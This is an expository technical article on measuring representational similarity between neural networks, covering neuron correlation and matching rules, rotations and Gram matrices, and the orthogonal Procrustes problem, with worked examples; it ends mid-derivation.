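# Comparing two neural networks' activations with neuron correlation, canonical correlation, linear probes and centered kernel alignment (CKA)

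## What is compared when two networks see the same inputs?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation, for each input. Two networks may agree on nearly all outputs and still have very different activations. Research on representational similarity tries to measure this difference. Researchers run both networks on the same inputs, record the activations of one layer in each, and compute a score from the two recordings. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes similar work in psychology and neuroscience, where one of the two systems may be a person or an animal's brain. Typically, both systems receive the same stimuli and neither changes during the comparison.

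One reason to compare networks is that training depends partly on chance, because a network's weights (its adjustable numbers) start out random. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starting points, and their accuracies on the ImageNet photographs were between 58.65 and 58.84 percent. Accuracies this close don't show whether the four networks reached the same solution or four different solutions of equal quality. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, also wanted to find out which layers correspond when two networks differ in design, such as when one is twice as deep as the other.

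Language models provide a more practical reason to compare networks. Researchers who study a model's internal workings analyze one set of trained weights, but they want their findings to hold for other models too. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) checked this on Pythia, a family of open language models, using nine training runs with different random seeds at each of four sizes. Trott looked for attention heads (components that carry information between words) that attend to the token just before the current one. These heads appeared at about the same point in training, near step 1,000, across seeds and sizes, but their position in the network varied much more. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tested whether a steering vector, a direction that changes the language of a model's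 replies when added to its activations, still works when transferred between a smaller and a larger Gemma model. It worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

### Columns and rows

Suppose a network receives four photographs and one of its layers has two neurons. The numbers here are invented.

| Sample | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1, centered | Neuron 2, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
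| cat | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| dog | 5 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| car | 3 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| lorry | 1 | 4 | −3 | −1 |

A table like this, with one row per input sample and one column per neuron, is called an activation matrix. X is the first network's matrix, with n samples and p1 neurons, and Y is the second network's, with the same n samples and p2 neurons. The rows must be in the same order, so that row 3 represents the same car in both, but p1 and p2 may differ.

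The two columns on the right show the matrix after centering, which means subtracting each column's mean (4 for neuron 1 and 5 for neuron 2). Centering removes any constant that a neuron adds on every input, since that constant doesn't help distinguish one input from another. From here on, X and Y are centered.

A convolutional network slides the same small filter across an image, so each filter produces a value at every position, and researchers must decide whether to count those positions as samples or as separate neurons. Li and colleagues treat each filter as one neuron and each position as another sample. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, do the same when they compare the same layer in two networks. When they compare two different layers, whose positions have no natural correspondence, they treat each position as a separate neuron.

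A comparison may go by columns. A column holds everything that one neuron did over the whole dataset, and Raghu and colleagues take that list of numbers as the definition of what the neuron represents. The usual way to compare two columns is Pearson correlation. For centered columns a and b it is

r = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

and it runs from −1 to 1. For the two neurons above, the top of the fraction is 3·1 + 1·3 + (−1)(−3) + (−3)(−1) = 12. The squares in each column add up to 20, so r = 12/20 = 0.6. Both neurons happen to sit in the same layer, but the calculation is the same when a comes from X and b from Y, and doing it for every pair gives a table of p1 by p2 correlations. Li and colleagues chose correlation because it does not depend on scale: if one neuron's activations all double, r stays at 0.6.

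Networks can also be compared using rows. A row holds the layer's whole response to one sample, and the dot product of two rows indicates how similar the layer's responses to those samples are. For the cat and the dog it is 3·1 + 1·3 = 6, and for the cat and the lorry it is 3·(−3) + 1·(−1) = −10. The matrix of all these dot products is called the Gram matrix, XXᵀ.

| | cat | dog | car | lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
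| cat | 10 | 6 | −6 | −10 |
| dog | 6 | 10 | −10 | −6 |
| car | −6 | −10 | 10 | 6 |
| lorry | −10 | −6 | 6 | 10 |

The layer separates the animals from the vehicles. No entry of the Gram matrix belongs to a single neuron, and the matrix is n by n for n inputs, whatever the width of the layer. A layer of two neurons and a layer of two thousand therefore give matrices of the same size, with the entry for cat and dog in the same place in both. The columns of the activation matrices can't be matched this way, because they correspond to neurons, which have no labels shared between the networks.

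### Why column 5 has no reason to match column 5

Suppose the example network's output is twice neuron 1 minus neuron 2. For the cat, with raw activations 7 and 6, the output is 2·7 − 6 = 8. If we swap the two neurons and each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, the activations become 6 and 7, the outgoing weights become −1 and 2, and the output is still −6 + 14 = 8. Reordering the neurons in any hidden layer (a layer between input and output) leaves the output unchanged in this way, because the next layer adds up the neurons' contributions and the order of addition doesn't matter. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, credit this permutation symmetry to Hecht-Nielsen's 1990 work.

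Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and as *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) notes, each hidden layer can be reordered separately. Random starting weights do not favour any of these orders, so two networks that learned the same ten neurons would almost certainly have them in different orders. In a classifier, only the output layer has a fixed order, because column 5 means class 5 in both networks. When the widths also differ, reordering alone is not enough. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) has to fit a map between two language models before it can use a direction from one in the other, because the two spaces have different numbers of dimensions and different axes.

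Reordering the neurons leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, but some other changes that preserve the output alter it. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. In such a network, we can double the incoming weights and bias of neuron 1 and halve its outgoing weight. The cat's raw activations become 14 and 6, and the output is still 14 − 6 = 8. After centering, though, the cat is at (6, 1) and the dog is at (2, 3), so their dot product rises from 6 to 15.

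Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, produced very small networks with spare neurons that computed exactly the same function but had almost uncorrelated Gram matrices. This is possible because one can add a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero, duplicate it and rescale the copies without changing the output. The researchers also found networks with different functions and highly correlated Gram matrices. These are constructed extremes, and the same work gives conditions under which choosing the solution with the smallest weights makes the geometry unique again. Still, they are a good reason not to infer what two networks compute from a similarity score. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, allow inference only from outputs to activations. If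 the outputs clearly differ and the final layer alone cannot account for the difference, the activations must differ somewhere.

### What a comparison may ignore

Two layers rarely match number by number, so a researcher has to decide which differences to ignore. Klabunde and colleagues list the transformations commonly treated as harmless in the literature. Four of them matter here, and each multiplies X on the right by a square matrix, so every sample undergoes the same change. Semicolons in the table separate the rows of the matrix. Before any change, the cat is at (3, 1), the dog is at (1, 3), and their dot product is 6.

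| Transformation | Example | Cat | Dog | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | [0 1; 1 0] | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | 6 |
| Rotation | [0.8 0.6; −0.6 0.8] | (1.8, 2.6) | (−1, 3) | 6 |
| Isotropic scaling | [2 0; 0 2] | (6, 2) | (2, 6) | 24 |
| Invertible linear transformation | [3 −2; −2 3] | (7, −3) | (−3, 7) | −42 |

A permutation only renumbers the neurons, while a rotation (here including reflections) can also mix them. The rotation in the example turns the plane by about 37 degrees, so each new neuron is a blend of the two old ones. A rotation preserves all lengths, angles and distances between samples, as well as the whole Gram matrix. Permutations are a special case of rotations.

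There is some evidence that rotations occur in practice. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) studied nine separately trained copies of a small Pythia model, using a dictionary of features fitted to one copy's activations. The dictionary reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess would, until a single rotation aligned the two copies. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and nobody has yet repeated the test on models with ten billion parameters or more.

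Isotropic scaling multiplies all activations of a layer by one constant, which keeps angles the same and changes all distances by the same factor. Allowing for scaling is separate from allowing for rotation.

An invertible linear transformation is any linear mixing of the neurons that a second matrix can undo, and it includes all the transformations above. It can also change which samples are closest to each other. In the original layer, the cat is 2.8 from the dog and 5.7 from the car. After the example transformation, it is 14.1 from the dog and still 5.7 from the car, so its nearest neighbour is now a vehicle. No information is lost, because multiplying by [0.6 0.4; 0.4 0.6] recovers the original matrix exactly.

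A similarity measure that is unaffected by rotations and by a separate rescaling of each neuron, which would cover the ReLU case, is also unaffected by every invertible linear transformation, as Kornblith and colleagues point out. This is because every invertible matrix breaks down into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation. For example, the matrix [3 −2; −2 3] turns the plane by 45 degrees, multiplies the two axes by 1 and 5, and turns it back.

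A measure that disregards a transformation is called invariant to it, meaning that applying the transformation to either layer never changes the score. Such a measure cannot distinguish two layers that differ only by that transformation. For example, suppose the cat is next to the dog in one layer and next to the car in another, and an invertible linear transformation turns one layer into the other. A measure invariant to invertible linear transformations must give both layers the same score against any third layer.

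Researchers disagree about whether that is a defect. Raghu and colleagues wanted this broad invariance. One argument for it is that the next layer multiplies the activations by its own weight matrix W, so activations XA followed by weights A⁻¹W give the same result, XW, as before. Kornblith and colleagues reply that such changes affect training. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts the weights, makes the fastest progress along the directions in which its inputs vary most, and networks from different random starts tend to share their high-variance directions. On this view, how much the activations vary along a direction is part of what two networks have in common. Even a rotation can matter when the axes have fixed meanings. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations with an axis that runs from "dark" to "bright", a meaning that a rotation would destroy.

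The kind of similarity a score measures depends on which transformations of the activations leave it unchanged. Neuron correlation measures whether each neuron has a counterpart, at any position in the other network, whose activation rises and falls with its own. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is invariant to all invertible linear transformations and measures whether two layers span the same linear space. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that researchers train on the activations, show whether a chosen property can be read from both layers. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), in its linear form, is invariant to rotations and isotropic scaling and measures whether both layers arrange the samples similarly.

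We can apply the four methods to the original cat-and-dog layer and the same layer transformed by [3 −2; −2 3]. The best pairing of neurons gives a correlation of 0.75. CCA gives 1, the maximum. A linear probe for animal against vehicle makes no errors on either layer, because in both layers the two activations add up to 4 for each animal and −4 for each vehicle. Linear CKA, which ranges from 0 to 1, gives 0.39.

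## Does each neuron have a counterpart in the other network?

To find out whether two networks learned the same neurons, a researcher can look for pairs of neurons, one from each network, whose activations rise and fall together. This requires a table of correlations and a rule for choosing pairs from it.

To build the table, divide each centered column by its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squares. Every column then has length 1, and the dot product of two columns is their Pearson correlation. If X̂ and Ŷ are the rescaled activation matrices, the table is

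R = X̂ᵀŶ

with p1 rows and p2 columns. Entry rᵢⱼ is the correlation between neuron i of X and neuron j of Y.

In the cat-and-dog example, the first neuron of the original layer has centered activations (3, 1, −1, −3), and the first neuron of the layer transformed by [3 −2; −2 3] has (7, −3, 3, −7). Dividing these by their lengths, 4.47 and 10.77, gives roughly (0.67, 0.22, −0.22, −0.67) and (0.65, −0.28, 0.28, −0.65), whose dot product, 0.75, is the top-left entry of R. Computing the other entries the same way gives R = [0.75 −0.08; −0.08 0.75]. Pairing first with first and second with second gives the average of 0.75 from the previous section.

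Reordering or rescaling the neurons in a ReLU network, the harmless changes described earlier, does not affect how well they can be paired. The sign of a correlation does matter, because every rule below treats two perfectly negatively correlated neurons (r = −1) as the worst possible match.

Correlation only measures linear relationships, so it could miss neurons whose activations are related nonlinearly. To check for this, Li and colleagues repeated their comparison with mutual information, which measures how much one neuron's activation reveals about another's, whatever the shape of the relationship. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

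### Choosing the pairs

Here is an invented table for two layers with three neurons each.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| x2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| x3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Different pairing rules give different answers for it.

| Rule | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best partner for each neuron of X | x1–y1, x2–y1, x3–y3 | average 0.80 |
| Best partner for each neuron of Y | y1–x1, y2–x1, y3–x3 | average 0.73 |
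| One-to-one matching | x1–y2, x2–y1, x3–y3 | average 0.70 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | x1–y1, x3–y3 | 2 of 3 neurons matched |

Giving each neuron its best partner is called semi-matching, because several neurons may share a partner. Here y1 is the partner of both x1 and x2, and no neuron in X has y2 as its partner. The score also depends on the direction of the matching. It is 0.80 from X to Y and 0.73 from Y to X.

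One-to-one matching allows each neuron only one partner and chooses the pairs that give the highest total correlation. Taking the highest correlations first doesn't always achieve this. If x1 is paired with y1, then x2 is left with y2 at 0.1, and the average correlation is only 0.60. Pairing x1 with y2 instead lowers x1's correlation by 0.3, but x2 can then be paired with y1, which raises its correlation by 0.6. This is called an assignment problem. Two layers of 96 neurons can be matched in about 10¹⁵⁰ ways, but standard algorithms find the best one without trying them all.

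A one-to-one matching can never have a higher average correlation than the semi-matching from the same layer. Li and colleagues found that the two rules gave most neurons in real networks the same partner, but where the rules differed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. They suggested that the networks may use different numbers of neurons to represent the same thing. If one network uses six filters for faces and the other uses five, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth filter with an almost unrelated partner.

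The mutual nearest neighbours rule keeps a pair only if each neuron is the other's strongest match. In the example, it drops x2, whose correlation with y1 is 0.7, because y1 correlates more with x1. The rule sets no minimum correlation, so it can also keep a weakly correlated pair if neither neuron has a stronger match. Researchers then need to compare the number of matched neurons with the number found for unrelated activations.

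### Layers of different widths

One-to-one matching requires layers of equal width. If Y is wider, a researcher can match each neuron of X to a different neuron of Y and leave the rest of Y unmatched. But as with semi-matching, a wide layer offers more candidates, so it tends to look similar to any layer it is compared with, partly by chance.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, illustrate the problem with three small networks. X and Y have three neurons each, and no neuron in X is correlated with any neuron in Y. Z's six neurons are copies of the three in X and the three in Y. (Strictly speaking, these correlations are cosines, because the neurons' responses have length 1 but aren't centered.) The semi-matching score is 1 from X to Z and from Y to Z, but 0 from X to Y. Anyone who saw only the first two scores would probably conclude that X and Y were alike.

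Their solution, soft matching, lets a neuron divide its match among several partners. The soft-matching correlation score is

s(X, Y) = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

where P is a p1 by p2 table of weights, none of them negative. Each row of P must add up to 1/p1 and each column to 1/p2. Khosla and Williams compare this to shipping goods between warehouses. Each neuron of X has a stock of 1/p1, each neuron of Y needs a delivery of 1/p2, and P is the shipping plan with the highest total correlation. Finding such a plan is a problem of optimal transport, a well-studied branch of mathematics.

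In the three-network example, each neuron of X has a stock of 1/3, and each neuron of Z can take only 1/6. Each neuron of X therefore sends half its stock to its copy in Z, with which its correlation is 1, and the other half to the copies of Y's neurons, with which its correlation is 0. The score is 3 · (1/6) · 1 = 0.5, and comparing Y with Z also gives 0.5.

The score is the same in both directions. For layers of equal width, matching a neuron partly to several others never beats the best one-to-one matching, so the score is that matching's average correlation (0.70 for the table above). A distance version replaces each correlation with a squared distance between columns and finds the matching with the smallest total. For columns of length 1, the distance is √(2 − 2s), where s is the score. This gives 1 from X to Z, 1 from Z to Y and 1.41 from X to Y. These distances obey the triangle inequality,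 so the distance from X to Y is never more than the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y. Two layers that are both very close to a third must therefore be close to each other.

Semi-matching is still the better choice for a researcher who only wants to know whether Z contains X's neurons. It correctly shows that every neuron in X has a perfect copy in Z. The soft-matching score is lower because it also counts the three neurons of Z that have no counterpart in X.

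Khosla and Williams also used the score to compare four image classifiers with brain scans of four people who had looked at the same 1,000 photographs. When they used linear regression to predict the brain responses from the networks' activations, the results barely differed between the networks or between the three visual pathways they studied. With soft matching, however, all four networks fit the ventral pathway, which neuroscientists associate with recognizing objects, better than the other two, and the convolutional networks fit it better than the transformers did. This agrees with what neuroscientists expected of networks trained to recognize objects, but agreement with expectations isn't an independent test of the measure. The scans also measured voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons, rather than single neurons.

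### Early results on image classifiers

Li and colleagues published the first large comparison of this kind in 2015. They used the ImageNet validation photographs to correlate neurons between four networks, each with five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, followed by three fully connected layers. In conv1, the correlation between a neuron and its best partner ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3. In deeper layers, more neurons had no good partner.

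| Layer | Neurons with no partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| conv1 | 17% |
| conv2 | 37% |
| conv3 | 63% |
| conv4 | 92% |
| conv5 | 75% |

The cutoff of 0.5 is fairly lenient, since a neuron with r = 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of its partner's variance. Even so, most neurons in the last three convolutional layers did not reach it.

A neuron without a single partner may still correspond to a small group of neurons in the other network. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron in one network as a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In conv2, predictions used an average of 2.5 neurons and had an error of 0.392, hardly worse than the 0.372 without the penalty. In conv1, they used an average of 4.7 neurons and had an error of 0.235, against 0.170 without the penalty. Many of the unmatched neurons in these two layers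 therefore seem to have had a few counterparts instead of one. In the three deeper layers, the errors were between 0.43 and 0.48 even without the penalty. The researchers couldn't tell whether the networks had learned different things there or the fitting had gone badly.

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) defines when two groups of neurons match. A group in X and a group in Y match if weighted sums of the neurons in each group can reproduce every neuron in the other, with an error of at most ε times that neuron's length. For centered columns and ε = 0.5, each group must explain at least 75 percent of the variance of every neuron in the other. Suppose X has two uncorrelated neurons a and b of equal length, while Y has a + b and a − b. No neuron in X has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in Y, but the two pairs match exactly as groups.

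Combining two matches always gives another match, so there is one largest match that contains all the others. The algorithm for finding it starts with all neurons in both layers. It removes the neurons of X that Y can't reproduce, then the neurons of Y that the remaining neurons of X can't reproduce, and repeats this until there are none left to remove. The similarity score is the share of all neurons that remain. Wang and colleagues also looked for matches that can't be broken down into smaller ones. Two networks that had learned the same individual neurons would have many such matches with one neuron from each network.

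They trained several common VGG and ResNet image classifiers five times each, from different random starts. Most convolutional layers had very low similarity, and in deep networks it was almost zero. Layers near the input and the output sometimes scored much higher, but even there the algorithm found few small matching groups. The researchers attributed the similarity near the output to accuracy, since two accurate classifiers have to produce nearly the same outputs. Near the input, each filter has so few weights that the layers cannot differ much.

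These results surprised Wang and colleagues, who left open whether the networks really were that different or whether their measure was a poor one. The algorithm may partly explain the results. Each time it removes a neuron from one layer, fewer neurons remain to reproduce those in the other layer, so a few failures can lead to many more. It also treats a neuron that falls just short of the threshold as unmatched, even if the other network explains most of its variance.

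### Matched neurons in language models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared existing GPT-2 models trained from five different random seeds. They found that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons were universal, meaning that they had counterparts in the other models that consistently responded to the same inputs.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied how the number of matched neurons changes as models grow. They compared models from different families, such as Pythia and OPT, at roughly equal sizes from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They ran both models in each pair on the same text, about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Because the models split text into tokens differently, the researchers first averaged activations over stretches of text that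 began and ended at token boundaries in both models. They then correlated every neuron in one model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, with every MLP neuron in the other, and kept the mutual nearest neighbours. For the largest models, this took eight graphics processors about 24 hours per pair.

The number of matched neurons followed a power law:

matched neurons = c · Nᵅ

where N is the total number of neurons and the exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Because α is less than 1, the matched share, c · Nᵅ⁻¹, shrinks as models grow. The language models ranged from about 40,000 neurons to about 2 million, a fifty-fold increase. Over that range, the power law implies between 7 and 15 times as many matched neurons, while the matched share falls to between a seventh and a third of what it was. Dravid and colleagues found exponents in the same range for vision models with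 up to 5 billion parameters.

Larger models also offer more candidates, so the matching rule alone could have produced the increase. When the researchers shuffled one model's activations so that they no longer lined up with the same pieces of text, only about 20 to 100 pairs remained, and that number didn't grow steadily with model size. Untrained networks also gave few matches and no trend. A looser rule, which accepted neurons that were among each other's top few partners, found more pairs but gave similar exponents. DINOv3 was the one clear exception among the vision models. Its counts didn't rise steadily with size, possibly because its training pushes its intermediate activations to resemble those from earlier in training.

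Why would the matched share shrink? Dravid and colleagues suggest that models have more features to represent than neurons to represent them with, where a feature is some pattern in the data, such as JavaScript code. A few neurons each respond mainly to one feature, and the rest respond to mixtures. Two models may agree on the important features but mix the others differently. Suppose the same feature dominates one neuron in each model, and let s be the variance due to that feature divided by the variance due to everything else. If everything else is unrelated between the two models, the neurons' correlation is

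r = s / (1 + s)

when s is the same in both. A feature that accounts for half of each neuron's variance (s = 1) gives a correlation of 0.5, and one that accounts for nine tenths (s = 9) gives 0.9. Neurons that mix many features in roughly equal amounts have a small s for each feature, so they're unlikely to find a partner.

To get the power law, the model assumes that the r-th most important feature has importance proportional to r⁻ᵝ, with β greater than 1. The network then divides a fixed total amount of "cleanness", proportional to N, among its features. Making a feature cleaner has diminishing returns, so the best allocation gives the most to the top features and none to those below some cutoff rank. The total needed to push the cutoff down to rank r₀ grows as r₀ᵝ, so the cutoff grows as N^(1/β), as does the number of features clean enough to match. The observed exponents would correspond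 to a β between about 1.4 and 2. However, the power law of importance is an assumption borrowed from earlier theories, so the good fit doesn't confirm this explanation.

The same explanation predicts that matched neurons become more specialized as models grow, and Dravid and colleagues found some evidence for this. In larger Pythia models, more of the text that most strongly activated matched neurons was code and mathematics. In one test, they used one matched neuron from a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to pick out JavaScript from code in six programming languages. It scored 0.98 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. An unmatched neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06. The test compared only one pair of neurons, but it suggests that the small matched share may include some of the easiest neurons to interpret.

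### How far a match can be trusted

If neurons in two networks are highly correlated, they respond similarly to the inputs in the comparison, but they may respond differently to other inputs. A neuron that detects dogs and one that detects grass would correlate highly on a set of photographs in which dogs and grass always appear together. Dravid and colleagues measured how much the choice of images matters by matching neurons between two vision models twice, once on real photographs and once on computer-generated images. The generated images gave about 93 percent as many matches as the real ones. About 80 percent of the pairs found in either run appeared in both, and the rest depended on which images the researchers used.

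Correlation also doesn't measure how later layers use an activation, because the calculation doesn't include the outgoing weights. Two neurons can therefore respond identically but serve different purposes in their networks. An average correlation of 0.5 may mean that every neuron has a mediocre match, or that half have a perfect match and the other half have none, so it helps to report the distribution of correlations as well as the average.

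Low scores are harder to interpret. The networks may have learned different things, or one may use several neurons for what the other does with one, as seems to have happened in the first two layers of the 2015 networks. In the extreme case, a rotation can mix all the neurons of a layer so that none has a close match, even though the distances and angles between the samples' activations stay the same.

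## Can two layers keep every relation between samples while no neuron matches?

Yes, a rotation can do this if the layer is wide enough. Let X be the activation matrix of a layer with p neurons, and let Y = XQ, where Q is a p by p orthogonal matrix. Orthogonal means that QQᵀ = I, the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

YYᵀ = (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

The two layers have the same Gram matrix, which determines the other relations between samples. The squared distance between samples a and b is a·a + b·b − 2a·b, and the cosine of the angle between them is a·b / √((a·a)(b·b)). Both formulas use only entries of the Gram matrix, so distances, angles and nearest neighbours are the same in both layers.

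### Four samples by hand

For example, the matrix Q = [0.71 0.71; −0.71 0.71], where 0.71 stands for 1/√2, rotates a layer with two neurons and four samples by 45 degrees.

| Sample | X | Y = XQ |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| B | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, −0.71) |
| C | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| D | (0, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) |

The Gram matrices are

XXᵀ = [1 −1 0 0; −1 1 0 0; 0 0 1 −1; 0 0 −1 1]

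YYᵀ = [1 −1 0 0; −1 1 0 0; 0 0 1 −1; 0 0 −1 1]

For A and C in the rotated layer, for instance, the dot product is 0.71·(−0.71) + 0.71·0.71 = 0, as it was before.

The columns are different. Neuron 1 of X has activations (1, −1, 0, 0), and neuron 1 of Y has (0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71). Their dot product is 1.41 and each has length 1.41, so their correlation is 1.41/(1.41·1.41) = 0.71. All four correlations are

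R = [0.71 0.71; −0.71 0.71]

No neuron of X has a copy in Y. A correlation of 0.71 is still a fairly good match, since it accounts for half of a neuron's variance. However, rotating two neurons can't lower the best correlation below that.

### Equal Gram matrices imply a rotation

Conversely, if two layers of equal width have the same Gram matrix, some rotation turns one into the other. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification via Collisions* and several other works prove versions of this. *Cospectral graphs obtained by edge deletion* (2023), a graph theory paper, gives a proof by reflections that is easy to picture.

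Let a₁, a₂, … be the rows of X and b₁, b₂, … the rows of Y. X and Y have the same width p, so their rows are all points in the same p-dimensional space. The points a₁ and b₁ are equally far from the origin, because their squared lengths are the top-left entries of the two Gram matrices, which are equal. A mirror halfway between them therefore passes through the origin and swaps them. Reflecting every row of X in this mirror moves a₁ onto b₁ and leaves the Gram matrix of X unchanged, because a reflection is orthogonal.

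Suppose the first k rows of X and Y coincide, and consider the next pair, a in X and b in Y. They have the same length and the same dot product with each of the k finished rows, so a − b is perpendicular to those rows, and the rows lie in the mirror between a and b. Reflecting X in that mirror moves a onto b and leaves the finished rows in place. If a and b already coincide, no reflection is needed. After at most n reflections, X has become Y. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the reflections combine into one orthogonal matrix Q with Y = XQ.

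In the four-sample example, the first mirror is the line at 22.5 degrees, halfway between (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). It moves A to the right place but sends C to (0.71, −0.71). The second mirror is the line at 45 degrees. A is now on that line, so it stays in place, while C moves to its correct position at (−0.71, 0.71). B and D also end up in the right places because they are opposite A and C. Together, the two reflections make a 45-degree rotation.

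For layers of different widths, *Volumes of orthogonal groups and unitary groups* (2015) gives a similar result. If X is the narrower layer and the Gram matrices are equal, then Y = XH for some p1 by p2 matrix H with HHᵀ = I. Multiplying by H is the same as adding neurons that are always zero to X until the widths match, then rotating.

### The rotated pair

With more neurons, a rotation can lower the correlations much further. Suppose X has p uncorrelated neurons of equal variance. Each centered column then has the same squared length, c, and its dot product with any other column is 0, so XᵀX = cI.

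Neuron j of the rotated layer is a weighted sum of the neurons of X, and its weights are column j of Q. When we take its dot product with neuron i of X, every term but one disappears and c·Qᵢⱼ is left. The squared weights in a column of Q add up to 1, so the rotated neuron also has squared length c. The correlation is therefore

rᵢⱼ = c·Qᵢⱼ / (√c · √c) = Qᵢⱼ

The table of correlations between the layers is the rotation matrix itself, as in the four-sample example.

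This also limits how low the correlations can go. The squares of the p entries in each column add up to 1, so their average is 1/p, and at least one entry must have an absolute value of 1/√p or more. A Hadamard matrix is a square matrix of ones and minus ones whose columns are perpendicular to each other. Dividing it by √p makes it orthogonal, and every entry then has an absolute value of exactly 1/√p, the lowest possible maximum. The smallest useful Hadamard matrix is [1 1; 1 −1]. If H is a Hadamard matrix, so is the block matrix [H H; H −H], which is twice the size, so repeated doubling gives matrices for 4, 8, 16 and up to 64 or 1,024 neurons.

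| Neurons | Every correlation, in absolute value | Variance explained by any single neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 64 | 0.125 | 1.6% |
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.1% |

From here on, "the rotated pair" means the layers X and XQ, where X has uncorrelated neurons with equal variance and Q is a normalized Hadamard matrix. One such X has 64 neurons and 128 samples. Each neuron has two samples, one where it is 1 and one where it is −1, and all other neurons are 0 in both.

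Semi-matching, one-to-one matching and soft matching all give the 64-neuron layer X and its rotated version an average correlation of at most 0.125, while CCA and linear CKA both give them a score of 1. Each neuron of X is exactly a weighted sum of the rotated neurons, but the sum needs all 64 of them, with weights of 0.125 or −0.125. A search for small groups of matching neurons would therefore also find nothing.

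The Hadamard matrix is the extreme case, but a random rotation comes close. The rotation matrix's entries are also typically about 1/√p in size, but a few are larger. In a layer of 1,024 neurons, a neuron's best match after a random rotation would usually have a correlation of about 0.1.

### When one direction holds most of the variance

Neurons in real layers rarely have equal variances, and many of them are correlated with each other. For the general case, let C = XᵀX/n be the covariance matrix of X. Its diagonal entries are the neurons' variances, and the others are the covariances between them. The covariance between neuron i of X and neuron j of XQ is entry (i, j) of XᵀXQ/n = CQ. The covariance matrix of the rotated layer is (XQ)ᵀ(XQ)/n = QᵀCQ, which has the rotated neurons' variances on its diagonal. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

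rᵢⱼ = (CQ)ᵢⱼ / √(Cᵢᵢ · (QᵀCQ)ⱼⱼ)

If C is a multiple of the identity matrix, this reduces to Qᵢⱼ.

Now keep the 64 neurons uncorrelated but let them have different variances v₁, v₂, and so on. With the Hadamard rotation, the numerator is ±vᵢ/√64, and every rotated neuron has the same variance, the total divided by 64. The formula becomes

rᵢⱼ = ±√(vᵢ / total variance)

If neuron 1 accounts for 90 percent of the variance, its correlation with every rotated neuron is 0.95 in absolute value. The other neurons' correlations are only 0.04 if they share the remaining 10 percent equally.

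The score depends heavily on the pairing rule. With the doubling construction, the first row of Q has only positive entries, so all 64 rotated neurons have neuron 1 as their best partner. Semi-matching from the rotated layer to X therefore gives an average of 0.95, while one-to-one matching can use neuron 1 only once and gives about 0.05. A high semi-matching score may thus come from a single strong direction that both layers contain, even if their neurons don't correspond. This could happen in real networks, since Kornblith and colleagues found that separately trained networks have similar high-variance directions. Rotating one layer at random and matching the neurons again is one way to check. If the score barely changes, it is weak evidence that individual neurons correspond.

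### Recovering the rotation

Given only X and Y, a researcher can find out whether a rotation connects them by looking for the Q that brings XQ as close to Y as possible:

minimize ‖Y − XQ‖² over all orthogonal Q

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, named after a bandit in Greek myth who stretched guests or cut off their limbs to fit his bed. Peter Schönemann solved it in the 1960s.

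Multiplying out the square gives

‖Y − XQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, so the task is to make tr(QᵀXᵀY) as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as UΣVᵀ, a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation. The amounts of stretch, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, are the singular values, and none of them is negative. Substituting this and reordering the product inside the trace gives

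tr(QᵀUΣVᵀ) = tr(VᵀQᵀU · Σ) = Σₖ σₖ (VᵀQᵀU)ₖₖ

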